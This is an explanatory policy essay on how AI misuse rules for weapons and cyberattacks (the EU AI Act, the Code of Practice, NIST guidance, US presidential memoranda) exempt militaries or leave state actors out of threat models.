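# How AI Weapons-Misuse Rules Leave Out States and Their Militaries

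## How a misuse rule can leave governments out

Governments and AI companies have written many rules, called misuse provisions, to stop people from using AI models to cause deliberate harm. These may be statutes, voluntary guidelines, codes that companies sign or clauses in a company's terms of use. Much of the concern is about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Armies and intelligence services have a long history with both, but many misuse provisions do not cover them, or cover one government's forces but not another's.

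*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives a fairly typical account of misuse. These draft voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, are for companies that build large general models. They cover the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security, but not accidents. Their examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and sexual imagery of children or non-consenting adults.

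Biological, chemical and radiological weapons are fairly easy to define without reference to who uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science on which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, defines a biological weapon in its glossary as a pathogen or toxin released on purpose to cause disease or death. A chemical weapon does the same with toxic chemicals, and a radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon whether an army or a cult releases it. The glossary's definition of a cyberattack leaves slightly more room for interpretation, because it requires a "malicious" attempt to get into a computer system, and few governments would call their own operations malicious.

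### States, attackers and uplift

A state actor is a government body, such as an army or an intelligence service, or a group that acts on its orders. A non-state actor is a person or group that acts under no state's authority, such as a terrorist cell or a criminal gang. The best-known legal definition is similar. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) describes a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Because of the word "lawful", an officer who sells toxins from a government laboratory on his own account is arguably a non-state actor, even though the state employs him. Hacking groups that a government tolerates but does not direct are even harder to classify.

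Safeguards need a threat model, which lists the attackers they should stop and the skills and resources of each. The AI Safety Institute asks developers to write one, as a set of "threat profiles", before they train a model. Each profile covers the attacker, the harm, the sequence of tasks that leads to it, and how much the model would help with each task.

Who gets onto the list depends a good deal on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a model gives a user. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people with a model and people with only the internet do at the same task. A student with no laboratory training might gain a lot, but the same answers add less for a state weapons laboratory, which already has trained staff, equipment and decades of files. A developer who ranks threats by uplift will therefore tend to put amateurs at the top and may never consider states.

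That is a defensible way to use a limited safety budget, but it assumes that models can teach experts little, and this assumption is getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting a protocol is far from producing a weapon, but if a model can outperform experts at part of their job, whoever employs those experts can benefit from it too.

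A developer also needs to think about people who would steal the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it have to specify the threat actors their security measures should stop, including insiders, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company could therefore guard carefully against foreign spies stealing its model without considering that spies might also be users seeking help with a pathogen.

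### Four questions to ask of any rule

"Military exemption" is a loose phrase, and people use it for several different things. Four questions keep them apart:

- Scope: whose systems does the rule leave out altogether? The clause that does this is a scope exclusion. The EU AI Act has one for systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.
- Threat model: which attackers do the safeguards have to stop?
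- Customers: which users may do what the developer forbids to everyone else? Permission of this kind is a customer exception.
- Conduct: when governments make a joint statement about misuse, does it cover what they do themselves or only what other people do?

The answers can differ within a single document. The AI Safety Institute wrote its guidelines partly under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden had asked for guidelines on testing AI, "except for AI used as a component of a national security system". In US law, a national security system is a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. The scope of the request therefore excluded the Pentagon's most sensitive systems.

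The guidelines do include states in their threat model, however. In a note on threat profiles, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of software flaws differently, and advises developers to treat them as distinct threats. The Institute did not write "foreign", but it is an American agency concerned with threats to American national security, so it is very unlikely to have meant the US armed forces. The guidelines can consistently exempt the US military while treating foreign militaries as attackers, so it is only half true to say either that they ignore states or that they cover them.

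A rule's threat model can differ from one harm to the next. Executive Order 14110 defined a dangerous model partly by whether it could make CBRN weapons substantially easier for "non-experts" to build or use. A state bioweapons programme does not fit that wording because it employs experts. The order's cyber test was whether the model could enable powerful offensive operations. It did not mention who would run them, so a state hacking unit fits.

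### One model, four users

Suppose a company sells access to a capable model. Its terms of use forbid help with weapons and hacking, and the law of its home country contains a misuse provision with a military exclusion. Four users each ask for help with a dangerous pathogen and, separately, for help breaking into a network.

The threat model determines the answer to both requests when they come from a terrorist cell. Misuse provisions are most clearly aimed at this kind of user. No exclusion or contractual exception covers the cell, so the only remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

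Whether a misuse rule covers a foreign intelligence service again depends on the threat model, which may include the service's request for help with an intrusion but not its request for help with a pathogen. Developers already report that groups with links to states use their models for cyber operations, and they look for and block the accounts of known attackers, so they expect requests for help with intrusions. On pathogens, Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. Those safeguards may well stop a state's microbiologists if they ask the same questions, but a company that tested them only against novices does not know how well they would withstand a patient, government-funded team of experts. The service can also try to steal the model, or run an open-weight model, whose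 files anyone may download, on its own computers, where no developer monitors its use.

To its own government, the service is a national security body rather than an attacker. That country's rules may exempt it, just as the law in the company's home country exempts that country's ministry.

The home defence ministry raises the scope question and then the customer question. The exclusion frees the ministry's system from any duty under the misuse provision, but it does not oblige the company to help. The company's terms still forbid both requests until it grants an exception, so the ministry needs both the legislature's exclusion and the company's permission. Even with both, the pathogen request is subject to treaty law, which bans biological weapons but permits protective work such as vaccine research. It may be hard to tell from the request alone which of the two the ministry is doing. The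 intrusion request meets no comparable barrier, so the company's contract may be the most specific rule that applies to it.

A private contractor is hard to classify because it is a non-state actor in everyday speech, but not under the Security Council's definition as long as it works under the ministry's lawful authority. Whether the scope exclusion covers the contractor depends on whether the exclusion is based on the user or the work. US law uses the work as the test, so a system that a contractor runs for an agency can be a national security system. Under the contract, permission for "the ministry" may or may not extend to its suppliers, and to their suppliers, depending on the wording. If one of the contractor's engineers types the same request into a personal account, the ordinary terms apply to him as a member of the public.

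The conduct question matters when governments tell each other what they will and will not allow, though it doesn't decide any of these eight requests when they are made. If two governments promise to keep advanced models away from terrorists, the promise covers only the cell on this list. A promise about their own conduct would cover the intelligence service, the ministry and presumably the contractor.

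### Why the military is usually outside

Sovereignty is one of three common reasons for leaving governments out. Defence is close to the core of what a state is for, and governments do not want a civilian regulator, especially a foreign or supranational one, inspecting their armed forces. This argument is stronger for a body like the EU, whose member states have kept responsibility for national security, than for a national parliament, which already votes on its army's budget and could write separate AI rules for it.

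Another reason is secrecy. Most misuse provisions work through tests, reports and disclosure of incidents, and a report on what a military model can do would be useful to an adversary. Secrecy can affect even a rule that does apply. Under the European Commission's code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a full, unredacted report on the safety of its model, except where national security laws that bind the company require redactions. The concern is legitimate, but it seems to be a better reason for using inspectors with security clearance than for having no rule. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether leaving states out of a threat model was a mistake. Bengio and colleagues note in their discussion of biological and chemical risks that relevant data are often classified, particularly on how state actors use AI.

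The remaining reason for leaving states out is that other law already binds them, so an AI misuse provision would add nothing. This claim is easier to check, and whether it holds depends heavily on the weapon.

On paper, international law covers governments fairly well for biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their member states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, and nearly every state has joined both. The conventions bind governments first and reach private people through national law. Both set out what members must do within their own countries, though the peace research institute SIPRI observes that the biological convention does so in less detail. The biological convention also lacks an inspectorate, which the chemical one has. Neither treaty substitutes for an AI safeguard, because they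 ban the weapons without requiring anyone to test a model before a defence ministry starts using it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep nuclear weapons, though it commits them to negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The argument that other law already binds states is therefore weaker for the nuclear powers, because that law mostly permits the nuclear weapons they have. Radiological weapons have no treaty of their own.

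The argument mostly fails for cyber operations. No treaty comparable to the weapons conventions bans states from conducting them. The UN Charter's limits on the use of force apply to cyber operations, and governments have agreed at the UN on voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, but spying on a foreign network or planting code there for later use often falls below the threshold at which the Charter clearly applies. An exclusion that rests on existing law therefore leaves its largest gap in cyber, where developers already report that state-linked groups are using their models.

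### The claim of a shared concern

These distinctions bear on a claim that has become popular in 2026, that the great powers share a concern about AI misuse despite their other disagreements. A clear version is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes with a note that the views are the author's own. It argues that "the major powers are beginning to agree" on the most catastrophic risks. It lists four: cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, mass persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The first two are misuse through cyberattacks or weapons.

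As evidence, it points to similar rules and draft rules in the United States, China, the EU, South Korea and elsewhere. Several single out models above a similar level of computing power, call for tests before release, or require developers to report serious incidents. It also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

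In the essay, the attacker is "a terrorist or rogue actor" when the risk is biological or chemical weapons, but a hostile state when the risk is cyberattacks. "Shared concern" could therefore mean that the powers fear the same third parties, and agreement about terrorists would be enough to show that. It could also mean that they object to the misuse whoever commits it. To show this, one would want at least one text in which a government accepts a limit on what its own forces may do with AI.

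## The EU AI Act's military exemption and its rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is binding, but the member states' governments helped write it and used their influence to exclude armies and intelligence services. However, the exclusion covers "AI systems", while most of the Act's rules on weapons misuse apply to AI models, and it is unclear whether the exclusion also covers models.

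### What Article 2(3) leaves out

The EU AI Act's military exemption is in Article 2(3). The paragraph first excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law". This adds little, since the EU has only the powers its members gave it by treaty and could not regulate those areas anyway.

The next clause is stronger, saying that the Act shall not "in any event" affect the member states' competences (in EU law, their powers to legislate and decide) over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. Because the clause covers only member states' powers, it does not protect the Pentagon or the British army.

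The clause that matters most for companies excludes an AI system "where and in so far" as it is placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the words "in so far", the Act can cover a translation tool when a hospital uses it but not when an army does. The clause applies "with or without modification", so the army does not have to change the tool first. It also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a defence contractor is treated the same as the ministry that hired it, as long as the purpose is the same. The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the Union for these purposes, such as intelligence analysis that a company produces on servers abroad.

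Unlike the clause on competences, the one on systems also covers non-European forces. On its face, it exempts a system that American troops use at a base in Germany just as it exempts one that the German army uses. The exemption doesn't make a hostile service's hacking lawful, because criminal law still applies.

Article 2(3) does not set up a procedure for claiming the exclusion. A company or ministry decides for itself whether its purpose qualifies, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

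### Systems with military and civilian uses

EU laws open with recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles but do not bind anyone on their own. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act deals with systems with more than one use.

When an army buys an image-recognition system that a company sells for civilian purposes, the company has to comply with the Act, but the army's use is outside it. If the army lends one of its own surveillance systems to the police for a manhunt, the system comes under the Act, even if the loan is temporary, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The police then have to make sure the system complies. If a company sells one system to both the army and the police from the start, the company must make it comply, though the army can still use it for defence.

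The recital also lists humanitarian work among the uses that bring a system back under the Act. If an army flies aid into an earthquake zone, some of its software might therefore be subject to the Act while the mission lasts.

It is doubtful that this would work well in practice. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that a military system moved to police work would usually count as high-risk. It would then need the full set of safety checks and a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. They ask what would ensure that anyone carries out those checks. The recital includes nothing that would, and the people best placed to notice the change of use are the ones who made it.

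### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had a narrower exemption. It excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. A recital limited this exemption further to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy.

Governments widened the exclusion within months. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, circulated a compromise text that added "or national security". *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from ECNL, a civil-society group that works on non-profit law, sets the two drafts side by side. ECNL noted that it was unclear whether the exclusion covered a company that built a military system on its own initiative, before any government ordered it. The final text resolved this in the companies' favour with the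 phrase about the type of entity. It also added "defence" and replaced "developed" with wording about placing systems on the market and using them.

ECNL and seven other groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, proposed an amendment that would have confined the military exclusion to operations under the common foreign and security policy. It would also have allowed national security exemptions only if they did not override EU law where it already applied. Negotiators from the Parliament and the governments agreed on a compromise text in December 2023, and the adopted Act includes neither limit.

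### The Court's case law and the critics

By then, the EU's Court of Justice had held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a state can't escape EU law merely by taking a measure to protect national security. The case concerned telecoms companies that had to keep customers' data for security purposes. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues from this judgment that the exemption covers only what governments do by themselves, and that when they impose duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies to those duties.

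Article 2(3) makes no such distinction and treats public and private bodies alike. Vogiatzoglou thinks it therefore arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which she regards as part of the EU's primary law and so superior to the Act. She says governments had already tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications that never became law.

This argument may go too far. The Court was interpreting an older privacy directive, which it found applied to the companies. That does not mean the EU's legislators must regulate everything they are allowed to regulate. They are normally free to leave private suppliers of military AI out of a new law. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more cautiously from the same judgment that the EU treaty did not require the Act to exempt national security or defence. That seems right, and it is still awkward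 for the governments, because it means they chose the exemption.

The Court also tried to define national security, which it said covers activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. Public security, which stays within EU law, protects much the same interests. Verfassungsblog distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. National security deals with grave threats that are present or foreseeable, while public security deals with a general and permanent risk. A company can hardly know which of the two its product will be used for. ECNL points out that a developer will not build one product for investigating a bomb threat and another for investigating an organised drug crime.

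Critics worry that governments will apply the national security label too broadly. ECNL warned that this could bring back systems the Act bans as unacceptable. It cited Pegasus, spyware sold as a national security tool and then allegedly used for ordinary law enforcement, with human rights violations in many countries. It also argued that the Act's requirements are very basic, mostly that systems be accurate, robust and secure, and that exempting whole sectors risked putting unreliable and insecure systems into highly sensitive settings.

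In Recital 24, the governments justify the exemption on three grounds. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaty, public international law is a "more appropriate" framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI, and security services have particular operational needs and their own national rules. The point about national rules is somewhat persuasive in countries where those rules are good. Constantino and van der Linden write that Dutch law already requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, similar to what the Act would require. They doubt that every member state has comparable rules.

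They are also sceptical about international law. The conventions they list, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, mostly cover how states fight, and they are enforced years after a violation, if at all. The governments' reasoning has still spread, and the Council of Europe's AI convention contains a similar exemption.

Most of this debate is about surveillance. ECNL's examples are biometric identification and spyware, not pathogens or attacks on power grids. The provisions that matter most for weapons are elsewhere in the Act.

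### Weapons duties fall on model providers

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, added AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list. The list does not include helping someone build a weapon.

The duties that do concern weapons fall on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network itself, and it becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Articles 51 to 55 single out general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. A provider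 has to keep technical documentation on its general-purpose model, unless the model is open-source and without systemic risk, and a provider outside the EU generally needs a representative inside. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware from intruders

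Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing or using CBRN weapons and help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and neither of these depends on who the attacker is.

However, the definition of systemic risk depends on where the harm falls, because it requires a significant impact on the EU market. A foreign army's malware attack on European hospitals would easily meet that requirement, but a European army's attack on hospitals elsewhere might not, unless the malware spread back to the EU. So even before anyone invokes the military exclusion, the Act protects Europeans from such attacks better than it protects people elsewhere.

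### Does the exclusion cover a model built for a military?

On a literal reading, a company that trains a large model for only one defence ministry would still fall under Article 55, because the military exclusion covers AI systems and a model is not an AI system. The legislators made this distinction on purpose. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for models to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems", and the European Commission tells companies that a model is not an AI system on its own. Article 2 also lists providers of systems and providers of models separately among those the Act covers.

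The other exclusions in the article also support this reading. Those for scientific research and for work before release cover "AI systems or AI models", so the legislators named models when they wanted to exclude them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short official summary, makes the same distinction. It exempts research before a "system or model" reaches the market, but its military exemption is for "AI systems". The Court of Justice also interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly.

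A ministry's lawyers would respond with the clause about competences, which isn't limited to systems. If the EU's AI Office could demand test results for a model that a member state had ordered for its intelligence service, or have the model withdrawn, that would surely affect the state's competence over national security. The lawyers could add that the literal reading oddly exempts the software around the model but not the model itself. The reasons in Recital 24 apply equally to both. This argument works only for member states, so a company that supplied a model in the EU for the American or Ukrainian armed forces could not use it.

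The model might also fall outside the duties because they apply to models placed on the market. A ministry that trains a model in its own laboratory for its own use probably does not place it on the market, but a company that sells the ministry a model under contract probably does, even if the ministry is the only customer.

The literal reading fits the text better, but it is hard to imagine the Commission using it to inspect a member state's classified model. A dispute is more likely over a commercial model that a company has adapted for a ministry.

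### Which attackers the Code of Practice covers

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code explains how to assess a weapons risk, which Article 55 doesn't do. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to assess four risks for every such model, including two weapons risks.

The CBRN risk comes from "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", or significantly increasing their potential impact, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The cyber risk comes from enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. This includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or increasing their potential impact in "offensive cyber operations", for instance by automating the search for software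 flaws.

The chapter's glossary does not define "malicious actors", but the term probably includes states. Lower barriers matter most to amateurs, but a greater impact matters at least as much to those who can already attack, and they are often states. The chapter also lists the number, motivation and capacity of malicious actors as factors that affect the risk, so a company that considered only beginners would be ignoring part of the code.

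A company could still leave states out of its risk scenarios without clearly breaking a rule, because companies write their own. The chapter asks only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and does not require any to feature a state. Companies also have a reason to avoid scenarios that involve states. When a company tests how much help its model can give, it has to match the relevant misuse actors' ability to draw out the model's full capabilities. A small team can match a lone extremist, but matching a military intelligence service with its own AI researchers is far more expensive, and the result is likely to look worse.

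No company would describe a customer such as a European defence ministry as a malicious actor. But the wording on cyber operations arguably covers a model that greatly strengthens a friendly army's hacking, because the part about greater impact does not mention malicious actors.

### Protection against theft

The chapter is much more exact about people who might steal a model. Besides insiders, a signatory's list of attackers to keep out, which the code calls its security goal, has to cover "non-state external threats" and "other expected threat actors". The glossary describes the non-state attacker in some detail:

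- roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months to spend on the operation, with a budget of up to €1 million
- major attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the company

A serious criminal gang fits this description, but a large state's intelligence service can exceed every part of it. The figures closely resemble the third of five attacker levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that the code cites as relevant guidance. The leading state operations belong to the two higher levels.

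So the code does not expressly require companies to withstand theft by states, but a company that expects a state to target its model must include that state in its security goal. The company must also take the model's capabilities into account, and the developer of one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service was interested. However, the company makes that judgement first, and the code does not specify a budget or skill level for a state attacker as it does for the gang. The code does expressly cover spies who get themselves hired, because its definition of insider threats includes industrial espionage by people who have infiltrated the company.

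The duty also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose files anyone can already download, and it ends when the company publishes its own model's files.

### One model, sold to the public and to a ministry

Suppose a company that has signed the code releases a capable model to the public in the EU, with safeguards that block questions about nerve agents and about breaking into networks. It then adapts a copy for a member state's defence ministry. The adapted version answers those questions, runs on the ministry's closed network and has no other users.

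| Duty | Public version | Ministry version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI systems | Apply according to use | Do not apply while the use is exclusively for defence |
| Assess and reduce CBRN and cyber risks | Applies | Applies on the literal reading, but not if national security competence prevails |
| Describe the version in the report to the AI Office | Applies | Same dispute |
| Protect the model's files from thieves | Applies | Same dispute, though the ministry will have security rules of its own |
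| Report serious incidents | Applies | Same dispute |

The code sharpens the dispute. When a signatory assesses risk, "the model" generally means all its versions, including advanced ones with few or no safeguards. The ministry's copy fits that description. The company must also tell the AI Office which versions are on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ. To protect unreleased files, it is supposed to keep a register of every device and location that stores them, but a defence ministry is unlikely to let a supplier list its classified servers.

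Even if the ministry wins the argument, the AI Office will learn a good deal about what the ministry's version can do, because both versions share the same underlying capabilities. The code also expects evaluators of the public model to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. But nobody outside the ministry and the company would have to consider whether it is acceptable to give this military user a model that will discuss nerve agents, or what happens if an officer misuses it.

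If the ministry lends its system to the police, Recital 24 brings the system back under the Act and makes the police responsible for compliance. If the company planned from the start to supply both the ministry and the police, the company is responsible. Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers to both kinds of customer will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't, and she doubts that the second will always be worth the money. If the ministry subscribes to the public version instead, its use is exempt, but the company keeps its duties for that model.

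If a foreign intelligence service opens an account for the public version of a model under a false name, the Act's national security exclusion does not reduce the company's duties, because the company placed the model on the market for everyone. If the service's hackers then use the model in a serious breach, the company faces the same reporting deadlines as it would if a criminal gang were responsible. It must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

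### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

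The code remains voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way, and signing creates no legal presumption of compliance. The Digital Omnibus confirmed this in July 2026 and also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act. The wording on malicious actors and thieves is therefore good evidence of what the Commission expects, but it isn't itself law.

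The same amending law changed other parts of Article 2 but not the military exclusion. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A military system that passes to the police comes back under the Act, but the high-risk checks that would matter most will not apply to it until 2 December 2027.

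## US federal guidance and state laws on frontier AI

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU AI Act. Its provisions on AI misuse are in voluntary guidance, presidential orders that a later president can cancel, and state laws. These provisions mostly exempt the federal government's own national security work, as European rules do for European governments. They are less consistent about whether foreign governments count as attackers.

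### The exclusion in NIST's draft guidelines

NIST AI 800-1 contains the AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse. The Institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The section on scope excludes most small, specialised models but doesn't mention the armed forces. The exclusion of national security systems appears only in a footnote, which quotes President Biden's instructions to the department in Executive Order 14110.

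This exclusion may matter less than it seems, because it concerns AI that is a component of a government system, whereas the guidelines are mainly for the company that trains the underlying model. A company that followed them would test its model before it knew whether a hospital or the air force would buy it. The exclusion matters more after the sale, when an agency adapts the model, removes some of its safeguards and decides which staff may use it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives civilian organisations that adapt models some advice on those steps.

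The legal basis for the guidelines has mostly disappeared. The second draft, which the Institute released on 15 January 2025, relied on Biden's order, a presidential memorandum of October 2024 and the National AI Initiative Act. President Trump revoked the order five days after the draft's release and rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The Act is still in force. The order contained the exclusion, but revoking it probably does not extend the guidelines to the Pentagon, because they are voluntary and nobody wrote them with the Pentagon in mind.

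The NIST guidelines also appear to still be a draft. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, ends on that date.

### State attackers in the two appendices

The second draft added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. Both mention states, but only the cyber appendix discusses them much.

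In the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers separate state actors from non-state ones. States, it notes, often have several expert scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities. It then offers three sample profiles, none of which is a state:

- an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to a laboratory
- an individual with a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field
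- a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money

A developer who wants a profile of a state weapons programme has to write one or get it from the US government.

The Institute's method for ranking threats also gives more weight to threats from amateurs, because it relies partly on uplift. That is reasonable for known pathogens, which professional laboratories can already synthesise. But the Institute also lists the design of new or enhanced agents as a threat, and a well-equipped state laboratory might gain more than an amateur from a model's design for a new agent, because the laboratory could produce it.

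The Institute's recommended safeguards follow from this ranking. It thinks basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated users. A developer may not need the strongest protection for its model's files unless it has identified a sophisticated, well-funded attacker. For more dangerous capabilities, the Institute suggests checking that users belong to a real institution. That would stop many lone extremists, but a state weapons programme can employ people at a respectable university or set up a company with a plausible name.

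The Institute repeatedly encourages developers to get threat profiles from federal agencies, which have classified information about attackers. This is sensible, since a company can't know much about foreign weapons programmes on its own. But an agency that helps developers identify potential attackers will not include itself among them.

States are much more prominent in the cyber appendix. Security professionals already distinguish hackers linked to nation states from criminals who want money, and the Institute suggests that AI developers do the same. Developers can then divide these groups by skill, such as the ability to use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and by aim, such as espionage or sabotage.

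The Institute's method for estimating cyber risk also gives states more weight. A developer first estimates the harm that a type of cyber activity causes now (the baseline), then how much the model would increase it. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the added risk is 25% of the baseline. The Institute warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. For example, the extra targets might be harder to break into, or quicker attacks might attract new attackers.

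Attackers who already do a lot of damage have a large baseline, so this method counts even a modest improvement to a state's hacking as a large increase in harm. The biological method tends to give less weight to attackers who are already capable. The two methods probably differ partly because there are many state cyberattacks to study, whereas the Institute says the limited history of chemical and biological attacks makes a baseline hard to estimate.

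The cyber baseline includes harm to US national security interests, and the appendix covers "malicious" operations. If a model made American intelligence agencies better at breaking into foreign networks, a developer following the method would be unlikely to count that as a harm.

### Biden's rules for national security systems

Congress defined national security systems in its legislation on federal information security. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command or weapons, other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. Routine administrative software does not count as critical to a mission, so an unclassified payroll program at the Pentagon is normally outside the definition.

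Executive Order 14110 called for a separate memorandum on AI rules for these systems. Biden signed it as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. His administration also published a companion framework, which listed AI uses that national security agencies had to avoid and uses that needed extra safeguards.

Most of the prohibited uses concerned civil rights. For instance, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. One prohibition concerned nuclear weapons and required a human to remain involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. It did not stop a weapons laboratory from using AI to design a warhead.

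The framework's list of "high-impact" uses was closer in subject to misuse provisions. It included work on sensitive CBRN materials that might unintentionally become weapons, and malicious software that could rewrite its own code without human oversight, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. An agency could still do these things, but it had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and monitor the results. Senior officials could waive some of the requirements.

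For a while, the United States had AI rules that partly covered its own CBRN work and offensive hacking. These rules required agencies to do the work carefully, and mostly addressed accidents. They did little to restrict an agency from deliberately attacking a foreign network with a well-tested tool under human control.

### What replaced them in 2026

NSM-25 outlasted Biden's executive order by more than a year. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The associated guidance almost certainly includes the framework and its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

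The new memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and in particular to get the most advanced commercial models "without delay". The agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable and operate lawfully. The memorandum also prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Its public text does not mention CBRN weapons or offensive cyber operations.

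The White House ordered more detailed rules within 90 days, by early September 2026: a new policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The annex may well cover hacking or weapons research, but the public would not know. The updated directive is less likely to limit cyber operations, since the 2023 version excluded autonomous cyber capabilities.

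Some limits survived the change. Agencies' existing AI policies presumably remain in force until the agencies revise them, which the memorandum requires after the new guidance comes out. Congress also declared it US policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A president can't rescind a statute, although a statement of policy is fairly weak law.

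Commentators disagree about the administration's approach to AI. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), reads the memorandum and another order from the same week as signs of greater caution. Trump signed the other order on 2 June. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), it set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

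I think both readings are partly right, because they are about different users.

 

The administration has become more cautious about what outsiders might do with advanced models, while removing obstacles to their use by its own military and intelligence agencies.

### Foreign states as a danger

The memorandum is much more specific about foreign threats than about limits on American agencies. The White House tells agencies to help companies protect their models from theft and from distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper copy on a model's answers. This help can include sharing intelligence and vetting staff. The Director of National Intelligence must also prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens US security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's two aims as faster AI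 adoption at home and protection from foreign adversaries.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but its duties now also include assessing adversaries' AI systems and looking for back doors and foreign influence in them.

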